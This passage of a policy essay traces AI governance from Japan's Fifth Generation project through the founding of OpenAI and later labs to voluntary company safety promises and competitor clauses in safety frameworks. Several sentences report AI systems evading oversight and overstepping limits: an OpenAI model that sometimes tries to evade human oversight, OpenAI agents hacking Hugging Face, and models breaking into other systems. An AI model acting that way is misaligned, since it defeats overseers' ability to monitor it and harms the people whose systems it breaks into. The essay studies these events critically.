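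Combining logic programming with parallel hardware was also harder than it had seemed. Prolog, the main logic programming language, searches for an answer by trying one rule and going back to try another if the first fails. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that coordinating this backtracking across many processors was so complicated that the designers left it out of their initial parallel language. That language therefore lacked one of the features that had made Prolog attractive.

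ICOT's plan did not include neural networks, which learn from examples instead of applying rules that a person has written. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected the Japanese to revise the plan as they went along, but Ray quotes a March 1992 article in *Nature* that blamed the budget process for preventing this. By the mid-1980s, neural networks and other kinds of parallel computer looked more promising. However, MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a 1,000-processor machine, and it felt bound to continue.

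Neural networks did eventually take over the field. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used one to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained it on graphics chips from Nvidia. Fuchi was right that AI would need parallel hardware, but the parallel chips that mattered came from the video game business. Nobody in 1983 could have listed Nvidia as a key actor, because it wasn't founded until 1993.

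Observers who expected Japan to lead AI were wrong largely because they misjudged which technical approach would work. Suppose an observer in 1983 gave Japan a 60% chance of leading AI if logic programming was the right approach, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the observer was certain that it was the right approach, Japan's overall chance was 60%. A second observer who agreed with both estimates but gave logic programming only a 30% chance of being right would have arrived at 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. In this invented example, the observers disagree only about computer science, but only the first would expect Japan to lead.

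Japan did well at expert systems, the technology Feigenbaum thought would matter. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* reports findings he presented in 1994 from an expert panel he had chaired. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan had caught up with the United States in the number and quality of its expert systems, and the number was growing faster in Japan. One Japanese housebuilder had invested about $3.5 million in the technology and estimated that it was saving $8 million a year. Feigenbaum's confidence in Japanese industry was fairly well founded, but expert systems did not bring the dominance he had predicted.

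Some of the project's defenders think this is the wrong test. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was basic research for the international community and never aimed at industrial competitiveness. Yet the Japanese plans that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote also promised "bargaining power", so Western governments were right to see a competitive motive, but they were too sure that the project would give Japan a competitive advantage.

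### Which responses kept their value

Alvey did badly at its main goal. Its evaluators found that the British industry became less competitive by every major indicator during the programme, and major firms passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership. A five-year research programme could hardly have prevented all of this, but Ray thinks Britain had also misunderstood what it was copying.

In the earlier Japanese chip project, companies did most of the commercially useful work in their own laboratories and shared little of it. They also knew what to aim for, because American firms had already opened the market. The Alvey programme was meant to make companies more competitive by having them share early research, which MITI's programmes had not achieved either. Many Alvey projects lost months while the partners negotiated who would own the results. Once a project had started, any major change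 of direction needed the consent of every partner and the government.

The Strategic Computing Initiative had the same weakness that McCarthy saw in ICOT, a ten-year timetable for discoveries that might not come. It ended in 1993 with reasoning machines still far off. But the Japanese announcement helped win support in Congress for more general research funding. The National Science Foundation expanded its spending on computing and AI. During the same period, it helped consolidate the American lead in packet-switched networking, the technology behind the internet, and that lead was valuable whether or not Japan succeeded.

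Similarly, the antitrust change remained useful because any group of companies could use it, against any competitor. By the late 1980s there were many research consortia. One of them, Sematech, began in 1987 with about $500 million over five years from the Defense Department and a similar sum from 14 chipmakers. It aimed to help American companies catch up with Japan in chip manufacturing. Exaggerated fears of Japanese AI had partly prompted the legal change, but it became useful in responding to Japan's real strength in memory chips.

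MCC survived by putting more weight, from the late 1980s, on results its members could use soon, and Ray considers it far more flexible than ICOT. The European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich, which three European computer companies set up in 1984 without government money, also adjusted its work as circumstances changed, and like MCC it had not promised a finance ministry a particular machine.

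Several programmes left behind trained people and working relationships. Alvey brought more researchers into the field and connected universities with companies. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considers the project's main effect outside Japan to be the change in how governments organised research. At ICOT, 184 young researchers gained experience in the first ten years, many in subjects that Japan had neglected.

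These benefits are hard to value, and people are tempted to emphasise them when a programme has missed its stated goal. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged that the Japanese project's economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", though he thought it might become enormous. Ray considered the experience of ICOT's researchers one of the project's more significant benefits but could not say when it would produce results. The main argument for funding people and general research is that, unlike a half-finished logic machine, they can be redirected to whichever method works.

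### Leading a technology or spreading it

Japan's wider economic challenge also faded, which the collapse of one AI project does not explain. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and some semiconductors, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such leads matter less than people assume. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate this argument with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

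Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in most parts of an economy. He argues that a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through ordinary businesses, which requires many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. On his account, computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, and this made the American productivity boom of the 1990s possible.

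David Kang, a critic in the debate, argues more simply that Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the size of the American economy. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

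But the two percentages can't come from the same measure. Ding estimates that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85% of the income per person, its economy would have been a little over 40% as large. The 71% figure probably reflects a strong yen. Kang's objection therefore remains a fairly strong argument against the idea that Japan nearly overtook the United States, though it doesn't explain why computers spread more slowly in Japan.

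Daniel Drezner's criticism matters more for planning. He objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. In the 1980s, an analyst measuring the spread of expert systems would have been impressed by Japan, while one measuring the spread of computers would have favoured the United States. Ding answers that researchers can now estimate from patents how widely a technology is likely to be used, before its full effects appear.

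Even if that works, the theory is about national economic power over decades. Ding uses it to argue that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI. It could help a government decide whether to train more engineers or subsidise a leading laboratory, but it does not identify who will build the first dangerous system. That system may do its damage long before the technology has spread.

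## Founding or funding an AI lab to influence the leader

Western governments responded to Japan's computer project by starting their own research programmes. In 2015 a few people in California founded OpenAI to compete with Google, which they feared would build the most powerful AI. Two years later a charitable funder gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly for a seat on its board. The founding and the grant were both attempts to govern AI, and they depended unusually heavily on particular actors. The founders had to be right about which company to fear, the funder had to be right about which lab would matter, and both had to choose whom to trust.

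### The fear of Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an AI company that Demis Hassabis and two others had started in London four years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI, and the founders' emails support this. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman therefore thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

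Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman may not have intended the parallel, but the original project also began as a race against one feared rival. Musk reasoned about DeepMind much as General Groves had about Germany. In February 2016 Musk put DeepMind's chance of creating a true artificial mind within two or three years at probably more than 10%, though perhaps not above 50%, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

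The founders worried mainly about who would hold the power. Musk said DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and the proposed remedy was to spread AI as widely as possible. In a draft answer for a magazine, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That might work against a leader that abuses its position, but it offers much less protection against weakest-link risks, which grow with every new holder of the technology.

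In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a leading OpenAI researcher, replied privately that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. Anyone who backed OpenAI because it promised to share its science was relying on a policy its leaders already expected to drop.

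Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the emails that helped them, so the collection is not a neutral sample. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a profit-making business without his knowledge. The defendants said he had known of the plans all along. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject the claims because Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, and PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. The emails are still good evidence of what the founders believed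 when they wrote them.

### Each new lab answered the last one

OpenAI's founders hoped to catch Google by hiring well. Sutskever told Musk in early 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less. On that view, a nonprofit with a good cause could compete with a much richer company.

Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI's later account, summarised by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million in the end, while everyone else together gave it over $90 million. Musk came to think OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and OpenAI says he tried and failed to make it part of Tesla.

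OpenAI's founding statement described a research company with no obligation to make money. But acting as a counterweight to Google required a budget on Google's scale, and only investors were offering that much, so OpenAI later added a for-profit arm, at first with a cap on investors' returns. By September 2026 it was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*.

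Three more labs followed, all started by people who had helped to build OpenAI:

- Former senior OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that research on making AI safe had to use the most capable models, so a safety-focused company would have to build such models itself.
- Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying that the world needed a third option besides Google and OpenAI, one devoted to seeking the truth. It has since merged into SpaceX.
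- Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. They promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any person, and to keep commercial pressure away from the work.

Some of these reasons may have been partly self-serving. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. But the fear of AI was probably sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and Musk's private emails about DeepMind are hard to explain as advertising. Even if the founders were sincere, starting another lab may not have been wise. Four sets of founders in nine years decided that the existing leaders could not be trusted with the technology,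 and each started another company to build it.

### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, took a cheaper route by backing an existing lab. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

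The grantmaker found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It thought that working closely with an important lab would help it respond to many different situations, whereas a particular line of research might suit only one. It also predicted that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence than groups that studied the risks without building advanced systems.

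That forecast has done very well, but the price was controversial from the start. Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), and gave OpenAI eight times as much. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it gained the endorsement of a respected safety funder instead.

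The $30 million grant probably mattered more than it seemed to at the time. It was equivalent to 3% of the announced $1 billion, but about 22% of the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit actually raised from donors, assuming OpenAI's total includes the grant. This makes it more plausible that the grant bought real influence, but also that it helped OpenAI move faster. Without it, OpenAI might have raised money elsewhere a little sooner, in which case the effect on its speed would have been small.

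Outsiders can't easily judge what Karnofsky achieved on the board, because directors' discussions are confidential. The arrangement was fragile because so much of it depended on a few personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that its technical advisers included Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and that he lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis helped to found Anthropic.

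Keeping the seat might not have helped much. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors then left the board. If a majority could not enforce its decision against the staff and the main investor, a single director could hardly have forced a change that Altman opposed. A director could still have persuaded people before a disagreement became a crisis, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy had said it was paying for.

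The relationships lasted longer than the seat on OpenAI's board, which was useful only at OpenAI. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, as did Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into how much was at stake in AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles behind it. People could move to another lab when it became important, just as the researchers from Japan's project could move to other methods.

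### Who has led since 2023

Epoch AI publishes the release date and score of every model that has set a record on its capability index since GPT-4. From those dates one can work out how long each company held first place between 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2026:

| Developer | Days in first place | Share of the period | On Open Philanthropy's 2017 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 81% | Yes |
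| Anthropic | 208 | 16% | No, founded in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 3% | Yes |

First place passed from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI either gained or lost it each time. Google, which OpenAI's founders had worried about, led for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn.

These figures exaggerate the differences between the companies. The index covers only released models, and many of the leads were too small to be sure of. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, but GPT-4's score has a margin of error of several points in each direction. A company could also be a close second for years, and the table would not show it.

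Open Philanthropy's 2017 list is a reasonable stand-in for one that a careful planner might have made in 2019. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field, and employed top researchers. Vicarious, a secretive Californian startup, was a possible third. OpenAI and DeepMind were two of the three companies that later led, and between them they held first place for 84% of the period. Vicarious never appeared on the index. A planner in 2019 could not have named Anthropic, the third leader, because it did not yet exist. But many of its founders already worked at OpenAI, so a planner who tracked people rather than companies might have been less surprised.

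A list containing only Google, the company Altman named in 2015, would have included the leader for 3% of the period. The founders may still have judged Google correctly. They acted on their forecast by founding OpenAI, and without it, Google might well have led for most of those years. The final outcome is also open, since Metaculus forecasters in 2026 gave Alphabet the best chance of developing AGI first.

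The newer counterweights have had less success. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of the record, but xAI never took first place, and its August 2026 model was about six points behind. Safe Superintelligence has no model on the index. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Stan, the Financial Times described the release as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI finds that American developers made every model at the frontier since 2023, so a planner who named a country would have done better than one who named companies.

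### When a careful competitor helps

The case for founding OpenAI assumed that somebody would build powerful AI in any case. If so, a more careful lab reduces the danger whenever it wins in place of a less careful one. But it may also make everyone hurry. Suppose that Google, left alone, would have a chance *g* of causing a catastrophe. A new lab has a lower chance *e* and wins the race with probability *q*, but the added competition raises both companies' chances by a proportion *c*. Founding the lab then reduces the danger only if

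(1 + *c*) × (*q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × *g*) < *g*.

If *g* is 20%, *e* is 10% and *q* is one third, the new lab lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 20% to 16.7%, before counting any effect from competition. If competition raises the chance for both labs by more than a fifth, the benefit is gone. If the new lab is no more careful than Google, any extra hurry raises the overall chance. These numbers are invented, but to justify starting a careful lab, its founders need to believe that they will stay more careful while racing and that the race would be nearly as fast without them.

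Some evidence supports the second belief. Musk's email about the $1 billion assumed that Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, so OpenAI did not start the competition from nothing. But OpenAI raced from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI then raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months. Brockman had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation toward humanity winning, but Musk's emails from early 2016 are about whether DeepMind would win.

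The model leaves out the main argument made by backers of such labs, that a careful company at the frontier can make the others more careful too. That would lower *g* in the formula. In 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a set of rules for what a company will do as its models reach dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Leaders of frontier developers also get a hearing that few outside critics do. In autumn 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI development needed to slow down.

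However, the same companies have kept accelerating. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports both the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's release of Astra, a model that had become harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who left in August 2026, attributes this acceleration to competition. He argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would be too damaging, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's worst partly by luck.

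Benton's argument is a reason to doubt the first belief, that a careful lab stays careful, because *e* may drift toward *g* once the lab is racing. It also makes founding later labs harder to justify than founding the first. OpenAI could at least displace Google, but each time Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index, it displaced OpenAI, the previous counterweight. How much good that does depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI, and a company's published rules are only partial evidence of how it will behave under pressure.

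### Whether safety staff should leave

Working at a leading lab is a smaller version of the same bet, since employees give a company their skills in the hope of improving its choices. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, argues against this bet in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). He writes that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He adds that each American company believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

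*The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) adds a reason to distrust the opposite advice. Many people who fund or study AI safety have jobs or friends at the labs, or hope to work there, which draws them toward cooperating with the labs and away from criticising them. Douglas's examples include the OpenAI board seat and the junior researchers who hesitate to criticise frontier labs. The popularity of cooperation among experts is therefore weak evidence that it works, though this doesn't show that it fails.

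The best reply to Bengio builds on his concession that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in October 2026. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the incident. If everyone willing to do that work resigned, outside investigators would have to rely on employees who cared less about it. Staff who stay can also act together, as when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace the development of frontier AI.

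The letter is also evidence that a company can easily end this kind of influence. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. Either way, Korbak and colleagues warn that remaining staff no longer know what those policies allow, and frightened employees are less useful to an outside investigator.

Resigning can have more effect than staying when it reaches the public. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, over the risk of human extinction, drew far more attention to that risk than most internal memos could. But people listened partly because Coxon had worked at a frontier company, and an employee can resign from a job only once. If all the safety-minded staff followed Bengio's advice at once, the companies might struggle to ship their next models, but they would also have few informed internal critics of later ones.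 A single resignation is less likely to slow a company that can hire a replacement. Benton's choice to join METR is a compromise between the two positions, because an experienced person stays close to the companies without helping to build their models.

Bengio would like some of those who leave to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio plans to secure billions more. LawZero is another new laboratory founded because the existing ones seemed unsafe. Like OpenAI in 2015, it has no shareholders, and it is unclear whether public money will protect it from the pressures that changed OpenAI. If LawZero stays behind the frontier, its methods will protect people mainly to the extent that the leading companies choose to adopt them.

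## Safety promises made by named AI companies

Founding an AI lab or buying a seat on the board of one costs millions and takes years. Most governments have tried a cheaper option: asking the leading AI companies to make safety promises. These promises require no legislation, but they bind only the companies that sign them. Since 2023, governments have collected four main sets of promises, each from a different group of companies.

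### Four lists of signatories

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly what the models could do. Longterm Wiki's copy of a government announcement lists the eight companies that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024.

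At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each committed to publish a safety framework and define the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level of risk. Four more companies joined later. The EU's Code of Practice of 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and about two dozen had signed it by August 2025. The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 met officials on 3 December.

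| Company | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Inflection | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
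| Nvidia | Joined in September | Joined later | No | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

Four of the original seven companies signed in 2026. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all four lists, and they are also the only companies to have held first place on Epoch AI's capability index since GPT-4. Even the first list, read as a forecast of who would lead, has so far included every leader.

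Inflection was the clearest mistake. It had raised $1.3 billion shortly before the White House event and looked like a serious contender. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Two months later Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, which cover frontier models, though by then it was unlikely to build any.

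The first list also left out companies that were just starting. Musk announced xAI nine days before the White House event, and DeepSeek began in China the same month. xAI joined the signatories within a year, but DeepSeek never did.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the 2026 accord but did not sign it, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both supply computing power to leading developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required. A company's signature may therefore be better evidence that the terms suit it than that it is careful.

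Chinese developers mostly made their promises separately, although Zhipu signed at Seoul and two smaller Chinese companies joined later. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. These commitments are closer to the 2023 White House list than to Seoul's because they set no level of risk at which a company must stop. They cover developers that the Western lists missed, but outsiders have little way to check what those developers do.

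### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the fullest test of the 2023 promises. It used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 50%. Apple joined a year after the first seven companies, so it had less time to comply.

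The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of the original seven except Inflection. All six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%, so the companies that mattered most did fairly well.

The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The rubric only measures what companies disclose, so a company could guard its weights well and still score low because it published little about how. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* considers this a flaw in the promises themselves, which were often vague and included no way to monitor the companies or inform the public.

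The 2023 promises were also fairly easy to keep, since none required a company to hold back a profitable model. The Seoul commitments did, but compliance is harder to judge because no company has publicly declared that one of its models crossed an intolerable level of risk. It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework. METR, the independent evaluation group, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025, out of twenty Seoul signatories. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

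A list of key actors can go out of date because the government receiving a promise changes, as well as because the developers do. The companies made the 2023 promises to an administration that left office in January 2025. Within weeks, Anthropic had removed the promises from its website, though it said it still stood by them.

The 2026 accord fixes part of the monitoring problem. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. According to Mascellino, the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from breaking into other systems, as models from three signatories had recently done. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

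The timetable agreed in December also sets a deadline for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These steps are modest, but the accord at least makes someone responsible for checking, which the 2023 promises did not.

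### Safety frameworks and the unknown rival

The promises that would restrict a company most are in its own safety framework, and companies have had to decide what to do with those promises if a rival makes none. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop.

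Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the new wording, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

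OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions were stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI would first judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser, because the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

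None of these clauses names the rival, so a company that does not yet exist could trigger any of them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits Anthropic with stating openly how it would respond to a rival's behaviour, but objects that the response only relaxes the company's commitments and does nothing to limit the harm once a careless rival appears.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

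*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American policy group ARI, concludes that all three leading developers, including Anthropic, have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI adds that no outside standard prevented this in any of these cases.

### Does the least careful company set the standard?

Critics worry that the competitor clauses let the least careful entrant decide how careful everyone else is. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards in a given year, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten, it is 65%. A promise made when there are three known rivals therefore becomes less reliable as the field grows, even if those three behave as before.

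The companies justify this by arguing that a second dangerous model adds little danger once the first is available. The argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for making a pathogen from a rival's model, another model that gives the same instructions adds less danger.

The case for a competitor clause is much weaker for accidents. Suppose each company's model independently has a 2% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. With two such models, the risk is nearly 4%. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model safer, so a competitor clause should at least distinguish between the two kinds of harm. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could do this if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

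Defenders of the clauses reply that an unconditional promise isn't credible, because investors and staff would press a company to break it when a rival was taking its customers. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it made the best-known unconditional promise and dropped it in 2026 because of competition.

If a rival cuts corners, a promise conditional on rivals' behavior is designed to give no protection, while an unconditional promise still gives some as long as there is any chance that the company will keep it. The conditional promise is therefore preferable only if the unconditional one does some other harm. It might, because companies may refuse to sign it or may secretly reinterpret it when keeping it becomes too burdensome. A company that openly uses an exception at least warns everyone else that the situation has changed.

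Conditions can also discourage known rivals from weakening their safeguards. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to relax its safeguards in response, OpenAI has less to gain from relaxing first. This works best among a few companies that watch one another closely and have something to lose. A newcomer trying to catch up may be happy for the leaders to start a race, or may never have read their frameworks.

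Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs, cloud providers and governments would file in advance what they would do in a given emergency. He cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. A registry could make companies less unsure about one another, though not about where the threshold for AI lies. It would still depend on newcomers filing plans, which Mengesha would encourage with rewards such as access to public computing resources.

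### Competing to be more careful

Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also raise standards, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

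If he is right, a promise can influence companies that never signed it, which would make up for some of the gaps in the lists. But it probably influences only those that compete with the signatories for staff, customers or press attention. It could lead a new Californian lab to raise its standards fairly quickly, while having less effect on a developer in another country that recruits at home.

Amodei also concedes that setting an example works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a bad trade. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. He sees less reason for a company to push for first place, since Amodei admits that it can set an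 example from second.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

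Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure for how long the delay postpones dangerous AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model simulates how AI systems speed up AI research. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even a three-day postponement works out to half a day for each week of delay.

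The main reason is that Anthropic's staff, helped by its existing models, can keep looking for better training methods during the six weeks and then use them in January. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this build-up of unused progress an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which examines a related idea, a shared limit on pretraining. Once a company resumes, it can quickly return to something close to its original path.

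Pretraining is also only one source of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted unseen data about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. A company that postpones pretraining can use the time for this stage, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that training existing models further after pretraining could be enough to automate AI research.

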